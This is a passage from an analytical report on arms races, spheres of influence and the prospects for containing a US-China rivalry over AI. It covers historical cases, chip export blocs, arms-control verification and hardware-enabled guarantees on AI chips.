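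Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested whether disputes that follow an arms race are more likely to become wars, using several measures of arms races and several sets of disputes. The link was positive and statistically significant in every combination Sample used, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. In one test, 14 of 53 disputes after an arms race became wars (26 per cent), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8 per cent). Disputes in that sample were therefore about three times as likely to become wars after an arms race, but about three quarters of those disputes still ended without war.

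All of these studies started from disputes, which creates a selection problem if arms races deter rivals from starting disputes. Suppose that, because of this deterrence, 100 pairs of rivals in an arms race have only 10 disputes, while 100 pairs not in one have 50. With Sample's percentages, the racing pairs would have 2.6 wars on average and the others 4. Arms races would then be preventing wars, but a researcher who looked only at disputes would conclude that they tripled the risk of war.

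Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified arms races among rival states between 1816 and 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. If arms races deterred conflict, the racing rivals should have had fewer disputes. They had more disputes and more wars. This is the best evidence in the debate that conventional arms races don't keep the peace.

The historical record is better evidence that arms races and war occur together than that arms races cause war. Two governments that hate each other are likely both to arm and to fight, and either might arm because it already expects a war. Gibler and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the causes of disputes from the causes of war and still found the association, but no such model can fully measure hostility. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, had already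 urged researchers to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious, and that question remains open.

These figures also come largely from the time before nuclear weapons, so the 26 per cent is not a reliable forecast for the United States and China. Some of Sample's later work suggests that nuclear weapons may weaken the link, which would fit the American and Soviet experience.

### Is the competition over AI an arms race?

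Smith defines an arms race as a lasting rivalry between hostile powers that leads them to compete in acquiring military capability. The United States and China are certainly competing in military AI, but it is more doubtful that the AI competition as a whole is an arms race. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree it is not, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Many prefer to call it a technology race.

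Calling the growth in AI an arms race implies that each side builds because the other does. But a company that builds a data centre because it expects paying customers, or because an American competitor is building one, is not reacting to Beijing. The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that private finance and greed set today's race apart from the Manhattan Project. He repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. The project also cost much less, at under $50 billion compared with more than $400 billion of current investment in AI data centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

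Commercial motives make a rival's growth less threatening, because rapid growth on both sides doesn't show that either is preparing for war. But they also weaken the restraint that cost puts on the race. Tirpitz's battleships earned nothing, and Germany eventually ran short of money for them, whereas a data centre can bring in revenue while adding to a country's potential military power. If *a* and *b*, which represent the restraint from cost, are small, even mild reactions to a rival can be enough to keep a race going.

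Governments are reacting to each other as well. Gibbons notes that a US congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme for advanced AI in 2024, and that US energy secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Officials who believe they are in an arms race can make the competition more like one, as happened with the missile gap.

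A model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz describes, combines the security dilemma with features of patent races. It suggests that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that investing in safety can even raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

### Where the nuclear comparison helps and misleads

Gibbons accepts one part of the nuclear analogy, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others might use to cause great harm. But the harm from a released model comes later, through many users the company doesn't control. Threats of retaliation may not restrain those users, as Fearon's worry about small groups suggests.

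AI chips are also harder to control physically than nuclear material. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda explains that only two elements are practical fuel for a bomb, and that inspectors can use physics to determine in advance how much of each is worrying. Computing power has no comparable threshold, because what a given number of chips can do also depends on data, training methods and design. Private firms also own most of the chips, while states have always controlled the nuclear material in weapons programmes.

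The American nuclear monopoly is perhaps the most tempting comparison for anyone who hopes to win the AI race. Dario Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which the United States and its allies would permanently keep the kind of advantage they had after the Soviet collapse. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* quotes this hope and argues that a race to superintelligence would instead make the United States less safe, as the nuclear race did. History gives this argument some support, because no country could destroy the United States in 1945, but the Soviet Union could within about twenty years.

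But the nuclear monopoly of 1945 is an imperfect guide to a monopoly on superintelligence. Atomic bombs did not help American scientists design better bombs, whereas AI already does part of the research on its successors. Using the bombs was also the only way to stop a determined rival from building its own, while a superintelligence might find ways to hold a rival back without open war. In the nuclear case, a few years' lead in one devastating weapon was not enough to dominate a large, determined country, but this doesn't rule out that some other lead would be.

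Hiroshima also made it obvious to every government that something had changed. Panda's essay suggests that AI may never have such a moment. It may spread through economies and armies more as electricity did, with each step looking only slightly better than the last. This would spare rivals a sudden shock, which might help stability, but the shock of the bomb was also what made governments consider plans as radical as Baruch's. Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe found that proposals which would normally have seemed naive got a serious hearing between 1944 and 1951. If AI arrives gradually, the great powers may never be alarmed enough to consider giving anything up.

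## When have spheres of influence kept great powers at peace?

Great powers can sometimes avoid war without giving up any weapons by staying out of the regions that matter most to each other. A sphere of influence is a region where one great power has the most say and largely excludes its rivals. Spheres have coincided with peace when each side cared much more about its own region than about the other's. They have failed when both sides wanted the same territory, or when one side saw the arrangement only as a way to postpone a war.

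### How a sphere works

The dominant power may only keep rivals out, or it may also direct its neighbours' foreign policy and decide who governs them. Latham (2022), in *Spheres of influence in a multipolar world*, places this control below colonial rule but above the leadership of an alliance. Van Jackson's *Understanding spheres of influence in international politics* (2019), by contrast, identifies a sphere by the stronger state's behaviour, and argues that control and exclusion can occur in an empire, an alliance or any other unequal relationship. NATO could therefore be an American sphere, to the extent that Washington controls its allies and keeps rivals out.

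Spheres can prevent wars because states usually care most about what happens near them. Suppose two powers would each lose 30 units in a war. Each would accept losses of up to 50 to keep the region on its own border, but only up to 10 to gain the region on the other's border. Each will then fight only for its own region, so both can accept the division. But if both would accept losses of up to 40 for a third region, either might fight for it. If each would lose 300 in a war, as might happen in a nuclear war, neither has good reason to fight for any of the three regions, though each may still make threats.

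Each power also needs to know roughly how much the other cares about a region. If they accept each other's spheres, neither has to find out by sending troops.

A power can claim a sphere without its rivals accepting it. Latham points out that other states largely reject Russia's claim to a sphere that includes Ukraine. A disputed claim may start a war instead of preventing one, because the claimant expects its neighbour to obey, and the neighbour expects outside help.

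Rivals can accept each other's spheres of influence without saying so. In *Spheres of influence in international politics*, the political scientist Paul Keal infers from the Cold War superpowers' behaviour that they had a "tacit and reciprocal understanding" about what each would tolerate. When the United States sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965 and the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, each government condemned the other's intervention but did nothing to stop it.

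Keal's later article, *Contemporary understanding about spheres of influence* (1983), explains why Washington and Moscow both denied having any such understanding. Washington officially regarded all states as sovereign equals, and Moscow claimed to be acting for socialism. Leaving the rule unspoken spared both some embarrassment, but it makes the rule hard to verify, because a government that stays out of its rival's sphere may accept the rival's claim or may only be afraid of a war.

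### How Britain gave way in the Americas

In 1823 President James Monroe declared the Americas closed to further European colonisation. The China Story's *Meridians of Influence in a Nervous World* notes that, in return, Monroe stated that the United States took no part in European wars over European matters. The US navy was far too small to enforce the doctrine. Stacie Goddard's *The Committee to Run the World?* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) explains that British sea power tacitly supported it, because Britain did not want Europe's conservative monarchies to intervene against the revolts in Spanish America.

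The Monroe Doctrine did little to deter European powers when the United States could not enforce it. During the American Civil War, Napoleon III of France sent an army to Mexico and installed an Austrian archduke as emperor there. After the war, the United States moved troops to the Mexican border and pressed France to leave. The French army had left by early 1867, and Mexican republicans executed the emperor that June.

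Britain accepted American predominance more fully after 1895, when President Grover Cleveland intervened in a dispute over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana and hinted at war. The British government agreed to arbitration. It won most of the disputed land in 1899, so it gave up fairly little by conceding the American right to interfere. In 1901 it gave up its claim to share control of a future canal through Central America, and over the next few years it withdrew most of its warships and garrisons from the region. It needed the ships nearer home to face the new German fleet.

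This peace lasted even though American power grew very quickly. Britain could yield because it had more urgent dangers elsewhere and because the United States did not try to take Canada. O'Rourke and Shifrinson (2022) argue that the American sphere reduced friction with the European powers and helped protect the new Latin American states from recolonisation, though it also meant American dominance. Trade and a common language surely helped keep Britain and the United States at peace too, so the sphere does not fully explain it.

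### How divided Europe became stable

In February 1945 the American diplomat George Kennan proposed to "divide Europe frankly into spheres of influence". His colleague Charles Bohlen replied that a democracy could not make foreign policy of that kind. Allison (2020) recounts in *The New Spheres of Influence* that Bohlen had changed his mind by the summer of 1947 and told the secretary of state that there were now "two worlds instead of one".

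The line that eventually divided Europe mostly followed the positions the Allied armies reached, though people often say the Allies carved up the continent at the Yalta conference in February 1945. At Yalta they promised free elections in the countries they liberated. Churchill and Stalin had come closer to an explicit division in October 1944, when they agreed on percentages of influence in the Balkans. Britain was to have 90 per cent in Greece and the Soviet Union 90 per cent in Romania. Stalin then gave the Greek communists little help in their civil war.

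Berlin was the main place where the line between the Soviet and Western spheres was unclear. The western sectors of the city lay more than 150 kilometres inside the Soviet zone, so Stalin could blockade them in 1948. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave, though he let the deadline pass. East Germany was also losing its workforce. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and August 1961, many of them through Berlin. That month the East German government closed the border and began to build the wall.

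That October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a Berlin crossing for about 16 hours before both sides pulled back. Kennedy had said privately that a wall was much better than a war. The wall was terrible for the people it trapped, but it stopped the flight of East Germans that had made Khrushchev anxious to change the city's status. No later crisis over Berlin was as dangerous.

The Soviet Union kept control of its sphere by force. When Hungarians rose up in 1956, Soviet troops killed about 2,500 of them, and some 200,000 fled the country. During the uprising, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said publicly that Washington did not regard Eastern European countries as potential military allies. The State Department told its ambassador in Moscow to make sure Soviet leaders had noticed the statement.

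The Soviet Union came closest to formal recognition of its sphere in 1975, when 35 countries signed the Helsinki Final Act and declared Europe's frontiers inviolable. But the text allowed frontiers to change peacefully by agreement, and committed the signatories to respect human rights. Dissidents in Czechoslovakia, Poland and the Soviet Union used that commitment against their governments. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to send in troops, and the Soviet sphere collapsed within months without a war between the great powers.

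### Britain and Russia divide Persia

Four years after the British army memo about a railway race towards Persia and Afghanistan, Britain and Russia signed the Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907. Without consulting the Persian government, they agreed that northern Persia would be Russia's sphere and that the south-east, which covered the approaches to India, would be Britain's, with a neutral zone in between. Russia also confirmed that Afghanistan was outside its sphere, as its foreign minister had first assured Britain in 1869.

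Latham writes that the convention ended the rivalry between Britain and Russia in Central Asia and let them cooperate against Germany. The second claim is stronger, because the two powers continued to have disputes over Persia. In 1908 a British company struck oil in the neutral zone, which both powers had left open partly because it seemed less important. In 1911 Russia forced Persia to dismiss Morgan Shuster, an American it had hired to reform its finances, and sent more troops into the north. By the summer of 1914 the disputes were so serious that Britain wanted to renegotiate.

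Britain and Russia never fought each other there, and they entered the First World War on the same side. But fear of Germany gave Britain a strong reason to tolerate Russian behaviour that it might otherwise have resisted. The convention helped keep the peace between them, but it also made German leaders more afraid of encirclement, which may have made a larger war more likely.

The two sides also seem to have wanted different things from the treaty, even though they had agreed on the boundaries of their spheres. Britain hoped that northern Persia would stay at least nominally independent, while Russian officials increasingly ran it as their own. *Norms in great power competition* argues that peaceful change depends on whether states have compatible expectations of what a sphere is and should be, and whether they will compromise over those expectations.

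### The Balkans and the Nazi-Soviet pact

Austria-Hungary and Russia never divided the Balkans. Bismarck, the German chancellor, suggested in the 1880s that Austria take the west and Russia the east, but neither would commit to it. In 1897 the two powers agreed to leave the region as it was, and the agreement lasted about a decade.

The smaller states' allegiances and borders kept changing, however. Serbia had been an Austrian client in the 1880s, but moved towards Russia after army officers murdered its king in 1903. Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908, and Russia, still weak from its defeat by Japan, had to accept this after Germany intervened. In 1912 Serbia and its neighbours drove the Ottoman Empire out of most of its remaining European territory, and Serbia nearly doubled in size. Austrian leaders saw this as a threat to their empire's survival, while Russian leaders were determined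 not to back down again. When a Bosnian Serb killed the Austrian heir in June 1914, the two powers had no accepted boundary between their spheres of influence.

The pact that Germany and the Soviet Union signed on 23 August 1939 set clear boundaries, which the Balkans had lacked. A secret protocol divided Poland along named rivers and put Finland, Estonia and Latvia in the Soviet sphere. Both signatories had the armies to control what they took, but the peace between them lasted 22 months.

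Hitler wrote in the 1920s that Germany should seek land in Russia, and the pact let him fight Poland, France and Britain first, without facing the Soviet army. The balance changed quickly when France fell in June 1940. That summer the Soviet Union annexed northern Bukovina, a part of Romania the protocol had not mentioned, and in the autumn German troops appeared in Finland and Romania. In November the Soviet foreign minister went to Berlin to complain about the troops in Finland and ask for a free hand in Bulgaria. The next month Hitler ordered preparations for an invasion of the Soviet Union, and Germany attacked in June 1941. Stalin had gained time and territory, but his army lost most of the new territory within weeks.

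### Which conditions mattered most

Latham lists five features of stable spheres: clear boundaries, a dominant power able to enforce its control, neighbours who accept their position, no overlap with another sphere, and recognition by other great powers. The cases suggest that a rough balance between the powers and slow change in their relative strength could also matter.

| Case | Clear boundary | Accepted by both powers | Order inside | Rough balance | Little of vital value in dispute | Slow change in power | Result |
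|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the US in the Americas, after 1895 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | No | Peace |
| Europe, 1945–61 | Except Berlin | Partly | By force | Yes | No | Mostly | Crises, no war |
| Europe, 1961–89 | Yes | Yes | By force | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Peace |
| Persia, 1907–14 | On paper | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Friction, no war |
| Balkans, 1897–1914 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | War |
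| Germany and the Soviet Union, 1939–41 | Yes | On paper | Yes | Doubtful | No | No | War |

The condition that best fits the cases is that the powers had little of vital value in dispute. They stayed at peace with few serious crises where this was true, and had crises, friction or war where it wasn't. Clear boundaries and recognition weren't enough in 1939. They seem to have helped in Berlin, but mostly because the Soviet Union was anxious to keep what it had.

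Peace in the Americas did not require a rough balance of power, because Britain yielded to the United States, which was becoming far too strong for it to match there. In the Balkans, a rough balance was not enough to keep the peace. Rapid change in relative power was dangerous when the declining side thought its survival was at stake, as Austria-Hungary did, and much less dangerous when it could give way and still keep something it valued more.

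Latham's condition that neighbours accept their position was not necessary for peace between the superpowers. Many Hungarians, Czechs and Poles never accepted Soviet control, and the two blocs still avoided war for four decades. But acceptance mattered a great deal for how long the Soviet sphere lasted.

Six cases can't prove much, especially when several of the judgements are debatable. The table also omits the worst superpower crisis, which happened even though the boundary between the spheres was clear. In 1962 Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, deep inside the American sphere, after Cuba's government had turned to Moscow for protection and Moscow had decided it was worth defending.

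### Did the spheres cause the peace?

Allison describes a sphere of influence as the shadow cast by a balance of power. If he is right, dividing the world into spheres is more like recording the result of a contest than preventing one. The Soviet army was already in Budapest and Prague, and American presidents did not try to force it out because they feared nuclear war. They might have done the same without the idea of spheres of influence.

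Fear of nuclear war cannot explain everything, though. The United States stayed out of Hungary in 1956, when the Soviet Union could barely reach it with nuclear weapons, and out of Czechoslovakia in 1968, when the Soviet Union could have destroyed it. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet army could have done terrible damage to Western Europe in either year. The nuclear danger also covered the whole world, yet the most dangerous crises came in Berlin and Cuba, where the superpowers disagreed about what each was entitled to.

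Great powers probably stayed at peace mainly because of the balance of power, and spheres of influence helped by making that balance clearer. When both sides knew where the other would fight, they made fewer dangerous mistakes. But once Germany believed it could defeat the Soviet Union, their agreement on spheres did not restrain it.

A sphere may also affect the balance in smaller ways, because the dominant power can stop its clients from dragging it into a war or fighting each other. Latham credits both superpowers with doing this in Europe, which had been very prone to war. The Soviet sphere was hardly peaceful for its clients, since the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, carried out only one joint military operation, the invasion of its own member Czechoslovakia.

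### The Concert of Europe

Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia formed the Concert of Europe in 1815, after defeating Napoleon, to manage the continent together. France joined in 1818. The powers agreed to meet to discuss disputes that threatened the peace instead of exploiting them. When the Greeks revolted against Ottoman rule in 1821, Russia had a good excuse to expand into Ottoman territory. Goddard describes how Austria and Britain urged restraint and the tsar backed down. The restraint lasted until 1828, when Russia went to war with the Ottomans.

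In a sphere of influence, the dominant power alone decides what happens to its neighbours, whereas under the Concert of Europe a change in one country was supposed to concern all the great powers. When Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, the five powers met in London, and in 1839 they guaranteed its independence and neutrality. If they had divided Europe into spheres, they would have had to decide whether Belgium belonged to Britain or France.

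The Concert's members did use spheres where they could agree on them. They let Austria crush a revolution in Naples in 1821 and did not stop Russia from repeatedly suppressing the Poles. But they had trouble with the boundaries. Goddard notes that Austria and Prussia kept clashing over control of the German states.

The great powers avoided war with each other for almost 40 years, after fighting practically every decade for a century. Goddard attributes this to leaders who wanted to avoid another catastrophic war, informal rules about when to intervene, and regular discussion. The powers also all feared revolution, but Britain did not share the conservative monarchies' wish to suppress liberal revolts abroad. The nationalists whom the Concert tried to contain also kept getting stronger. Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimea from 1854, and Prussia then defeated Austria and France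 in the wars that unified Germany.

### Who pays for the peace

The main objection to spheres of influence is that they harm smaller states. Persians had no say in the convention of 1907, and Hungarians who hoped for American help in 1956 got none. Stephen Walt observes in *What Spheres of Influence Are—and Aren’t* (2026) that most critics object on moral grounds, because they think a powerful country has no right to decide whom its neighbours may trade or ally with.

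Spheres of influence may also be unstable in practice, because people who resent them may revolt, and the dominant power may then want more territory to protect what it already has. Toft doubts that Russia would be satisfied with Ukraine, or China with Taiwan. In *The Return of Spheres of Influence*, Toft also expects American allies in Asia to look for other protection if Washington seems ready to abandon them, perhaps including their own nuclear weapons. A deal meant to calm two great powers could therefore lead several more countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

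Defenders of spheres reply that the alternative is often worse. Allison argues that refusing to accept a rival's power near its borders has led to serious failures. In 1950, General Douglas MacArthur's advance towards the Chinese border brought China into the Korean War. Latham adds that a country usually cares more about its neighbourhood than a distant rival does, so the rival's promises to defend small states there may not be credible. Encouraging a small state to resist and then failing to help it can be crueller than never promising help.

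O'Rourke and Shifrinson also argue that spheres don't always harm weaker states, since a liberal order developed inside the American-led bloc in Europe. That is a fair point, but whether a sphere harms weaker states depends mostly on which power is in charge. Unlike West Germans, East Germans could not vote out their government.

A small state doesn't have to belong to one power or the other, though this argument often assumes it must. The Soviet Union and the three Western powers occupied Austria after the Second World War, but all four withdrew in 1955 and it became neutral. Finland deferred to Moscow in foreign policy but kept its democracy. Neither arrangement would have worked if a great power had considered the country vital, but both show that rivals can sometimes separate their armies without putting the people between them under either side's rule.

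### The return of spheres in 2025 and 2026

For much of the period after the Cold War, American officials said that spheres of influence were obsolete. Allison thinks they could say so because almost the whole world had become an American sphere. In late 2025 the second Trump administration openly claimed a sphere in its National Security Strategy, promising to enforce a new version of the Monroe Doctrine. In early 2026 American forces removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

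Goddard argued in 2025 that Trump wanted great-power "collusion", in which strong leaders manage the world together and each does as he likes in his own region. Toft compared a possible deal over Ukraine with Yalta, but acknowledged that accepting each other's spheres could help the United States, China and Russia avoid a nuclear war. The American Conservative's *Trump is Reviving ‘Spheres of Influence.’ That’s a Good Thing* welcomed the revival as an overdue recognition of reality. CEPA's *Spheres of Influence Won’t Help the US* (2026) called sacrificing small nations a dead end and warned that the United States had more to lose than Russia or China.

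Some critics doubt that the great powers are dividing the world into spheres of influence. In Brookings' *Redrawing global boundaries?*, a discussion among seven experts, Ryan Hass points out that Washington has shown no wish to leave Asia to China. Thomas Wright calls Washington's policy "spheres for me but not thee". Patricia Kim thinks Beijing would quietly welcome a real division, because it would lose little by accepting American dominance in Latin America and would gain much more freedom to act over Taiwan and the South China Sea.

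The United States would find it difficult to exclude China from the Americas anyway. William Galston reports that China has invested about $223 billion in South America over two decades and that its annual trade with Latin America exceeds $500 billion. A navy can turn back warships, but Washington has no obvious way to make Peru cancel a contract for a Chinese-run port. China would also face resistance to a sphere of influence in Asia. Hass notes that China has 14 neighbours, four of them nuclear powers, and that none seems willing to give up an independent foreign policy.

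Trump, Xi and Putin were due to hold their first three-way summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The day before, Cook (2026) reported in *How Trump, Xi and Putin want to divide up the world map* that some were already calling it "Yalta 2.0", although few expected concrete agreements.

Taiwan would be the hardest place to draw a line. China considers the island part of its territory, and Toft argues that the United States cannot let China control access to the advanced chips made there. By the time the fighting in Europe stopped in 1945, the Allied armies had settled most of the line through the continent. No army has settled the question of Taiwan, and a division into spheres would be meant to prevent a war to settle it.

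## Could spheres of influence or agreed limits contain a rivalry over AI?

Great powers can divide the equipment behind AI much more easily than they can divide AI's effects. Chips, data centres and power stations sit in particular places, but a cyberattack run from one data centre can reach almost any country. Dividing the world into American and Chinese spheres might settle who supplies whom and still leave each government afraid of the other's AI. Agreed limits would address that fear more directly, but so far the two governments have agreed only to talk, to warn each other about accidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions.

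### Would a sphere cover what the rivals fear?

A stable sphere of influence needs a boundary that both sides can see. Hardware can have one, since a satellite can find a data centre in Brazil and a government can usually learn whose chips are in it. Software is different because once a Chinese company has released an open-weight model, a programmer in Texas can download it as easily as one in Shanghai.

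A sphere of influence also requires the dominant power to keep its rival out. The United States can press an ally not to buy Chinese chips, but it can't keep Chinese hackers out of the ally's networks, and China has the same problem with American hackers. Everyone knew that the tanks that entered Prague in 1968 were Soviet, but hackers can hide or blame someone else, so both governments could publicly accept a boundary and still cross it every day.

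Spheres of influence have also worked better when relative power changed slowly. The balance in AI has changed slowly so far, with the best Chinese models staying months behind American ones for several years. But if advances in AI research began to compound, a division that seemed fair could look unreasonable to the stronger side a year later.

Even a perfect boundary between spheres of influence would not contain the main danger, because spheres cover what great powers do in other countries, and the argument that AI makes stability impossible is mostly about what they do at home. In 1956 Washington could leave Hungary to Moscow partly because controlling Hungary did not improve Soviet missiles. If China trained a superintelligence in Inner Mongolia, Washington would be just as frightened even though China had stayed well inside its own sphere.

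### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those American AI companies depend on, and China claims the island as its own. Xi Jinping told President Trump in Beijing in May 2026 that disagreement over Taiwan could lead to conflict, according to The Standard's *Trump lauds biggest summit as Xi talks tackle trade Iran* (2026). The White House fact sheet on the visit did not mention Taiwan, as The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* noted. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted to gain time, avoid new export controls and get Washington to restrain Taiwan.

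Many Americans would resist that. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research organisation in Washington, calls Taiwan a key part of the First Island Chain, the line of islands off China's coast, and the chain a core American interest. It wants Trump to keep arms sales to Taiwan out of any bargain with Beijing.

AI makes Taiwan more valuable to both sides, but an invader would struggle to use its chip factories. They depend on Dutch machines, foreign chemicals and constant maintenance, and a war might well wreck them. This gives China less reason to invade for the chips, but it doesn't remove the danger. China can't legally buy the best chips from those factories anyway, so if they stopped working, American AI would probably lose more than Chinese AI, although China's wider economy would also suffer badly.

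The United States is trying to move some of this production to Arizona, which could make Taiwan less important to it. Suppose a war would bring each side losses of 30, and each would accept up to 40 to keep the island out of the other's hands. Either might then fight. If American factories could replace Taiwan's, the United States might accept losses of only 20 and would stay out. The two powers would no longer both have a vital interest in Taiwan, but the Taiwanese would lose American protection. China would also have a reason to wait, since American intervention would become less likely every year. But Heritage's case also rests on geography, so new factories in Arizona may not reduce the losses the United States would accept by nearly that much.

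### American and Chinese technology blocs

The US government has already tried to divide the world by AI supplier. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, adversaries such as China and Russia could not buy them, and everyone else faced limits. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the rule and began promoting exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software.

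Joining one bloc can mean giving up the other's equipment. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese hardware around the time of Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the company in 2024. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. The new measures also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

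China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July (Asia Times, 2026). Chinese commentators expect American restrictions to push the country's firms further towards self-sufficiency. Orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence, offer some evidence of this. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry. He added that it was probably many years behind, though as an American official he has an interest in saying so.

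Spheres of influence in AI are weak so far. A country that signs an AI partnership with China can still buy American chips and run a Chinese model on them. It can also choose differently when the chips need replacing, whereas Hungary could not make the Soviet army leave during the Cold War.

More complete blocs might make the rivalry less safe in some ways. Washington can now threaten to withhold chips that Chinese companies want. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rewards for a rival work best when they are continuous but last only as long as the rival behaves well. Chip sales fit this, but only while China needs them. If each side had its own factories, models and customers, neither could put much pressure on the other without force, and each would lose less if the other's AI industry were destroyed.

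### Why arms control struggles with AI

Agreed limits would not depend on who controls which country, but each government would need to check that the other was complying. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, where checks thorough enough to be useful would reveal too much.

A technology is hard to limit by agreement when its military and civilian uses look alike and it is used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that inspectors would have to look almost everywhere. Tanks have neither feature. Nuclear technology has the first, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear work is confined to a small number of special facilities, and an inspector who visits a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. States could therefore accept inspections by the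 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

An "IAEA for AI" would have a much harder job than the IAEA does. Software that plans deliveries can also coordinate drone swarms, so an inspector might need to see the algorithms, the training data and how each organisation uses them. A rival could use that information to copy the system or find its weak points. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the risks of openness would outweigh the benefits of restraint, even if both sides wanted restraint.

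AI could also make other weapons harder to control. A warship is easy to recognise partly because it needs room for a crew. A self-steering cargo ship could carry hidden missile launchers and look like any other cargo ship.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use a missile treaty to show what AI verification lacks. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has an equivalent way to identify a harmful AI system. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network produces its answers, but not well enough to persuade a suspicious government.

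The dead-zone argument is more convincing against limits on what AI may do than against limits on a country's computing power. Large data centres are visible, and inspectors could count chips without reading anyone's software.

### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form a cartel that keeps military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, rather than trying to limit AI itself. Members would put cryptographic watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and isolated networks, and accept regular audits. Other countries would have to follow the same rules to get advanced military AI from the members.

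A political choice can make weapons easier to recognise, as happened with rockets during the Cold War. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and satellite launch rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they were putting the missiles in hardened underground silos so the missiles could survive an attack, while civilian space agencies kept using liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. This made the missiles easy to tell apart from the space rockets, although neither government did it to help inspectors.

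The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that export nuclear technology, is a model for the cartel. The group shut India out of sensitive trade until 2008, when it granted the country an exemption. Companies might join an AI version to win government contracts, keep access to large markets and get official help with the cost of compliance.

A watermark can prove that a system is military, but a government that wanted to cheat would leave it out, so an unmarked system might also be military. Finding such systems would bring back the problem of intrusive inspections. The proposal may still help with honest mistakes. If military drones carried a recognisable signal, a border guard would be less likely to mistake a delivery drone for an attack.

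Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel can work only if nobody can keep a secret advantage for long, cheating gains little, and being first to AGI doesn't let a state eliminate its adversaries. Three months of secret progress would bring a modest advantage at METR's current doubling rate, but an eightfold one if capability doubled every month. The cartel would therefore work best if AI leads didn't compound much, but that is also when rivals would need it least.

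### Chips that could report on themselves

Hardware might offer a way out of the dead zone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a small security processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Two governments might agree, for example, to cap the computation used in any training run. The processor would record what the chip did and issue a statement that the other government could verify without seeing the model or its data. In a stricter version, it would also stop the chip from exceeding the limit.

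Each government would suspect the other of building a back door into any security processor it made. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own processor, with both installed in every device. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs didn't match. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie put the cost of two processors at 10 per cent of the price of the AI chip, compared with 5 per cent for one.

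Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they took apart one in every 1,000 finished devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices slipped into production. With 5,000 altered devices the chance would be over 99 per cent, but with one it would be 0.1 per cent. Sampling is therefore useful for policing large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but does little to prevent the theft of a powerful model, since one altered device might be enough.

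Security processors could verify the size of a model, the amount of training data or the total computation in a run. They might also show that a data centre was not doing AI work. Military uses are much harder to verify. It would be hard to determine from a chip whether the drone it controlled was dropping packages or bombs, and an army could replace the restricted chip once a war began. Governments would also have to register or retire the powerful chips that have no security processor.

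A limit on computation also gets weaker over time. If better methods every year tripled what AI developers could achieve with the same computation, a fixed limit would allow nine times as much after two years. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that AI could drive this progress, so the country with more chips overall might still pull ahead.

States might make two kinds of promise with this technology. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any country from getting too far ahead, for instance by setting equal limits or sharing the best models. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader keep its lead as long as it did not threaten others' survival, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

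The leader would prefer the sovereignty guarantee because it would give up much less than under equal limits. The follower has good reason to refuse, because it could check for a large missile-defence system but not for a technology that no one had yet imagined. By the time such a technology appeared, the follower might be too weak to object. This is the commitment problem again, and it gives the follower a reason to demand equal limits early, while it still has some bargaining power.

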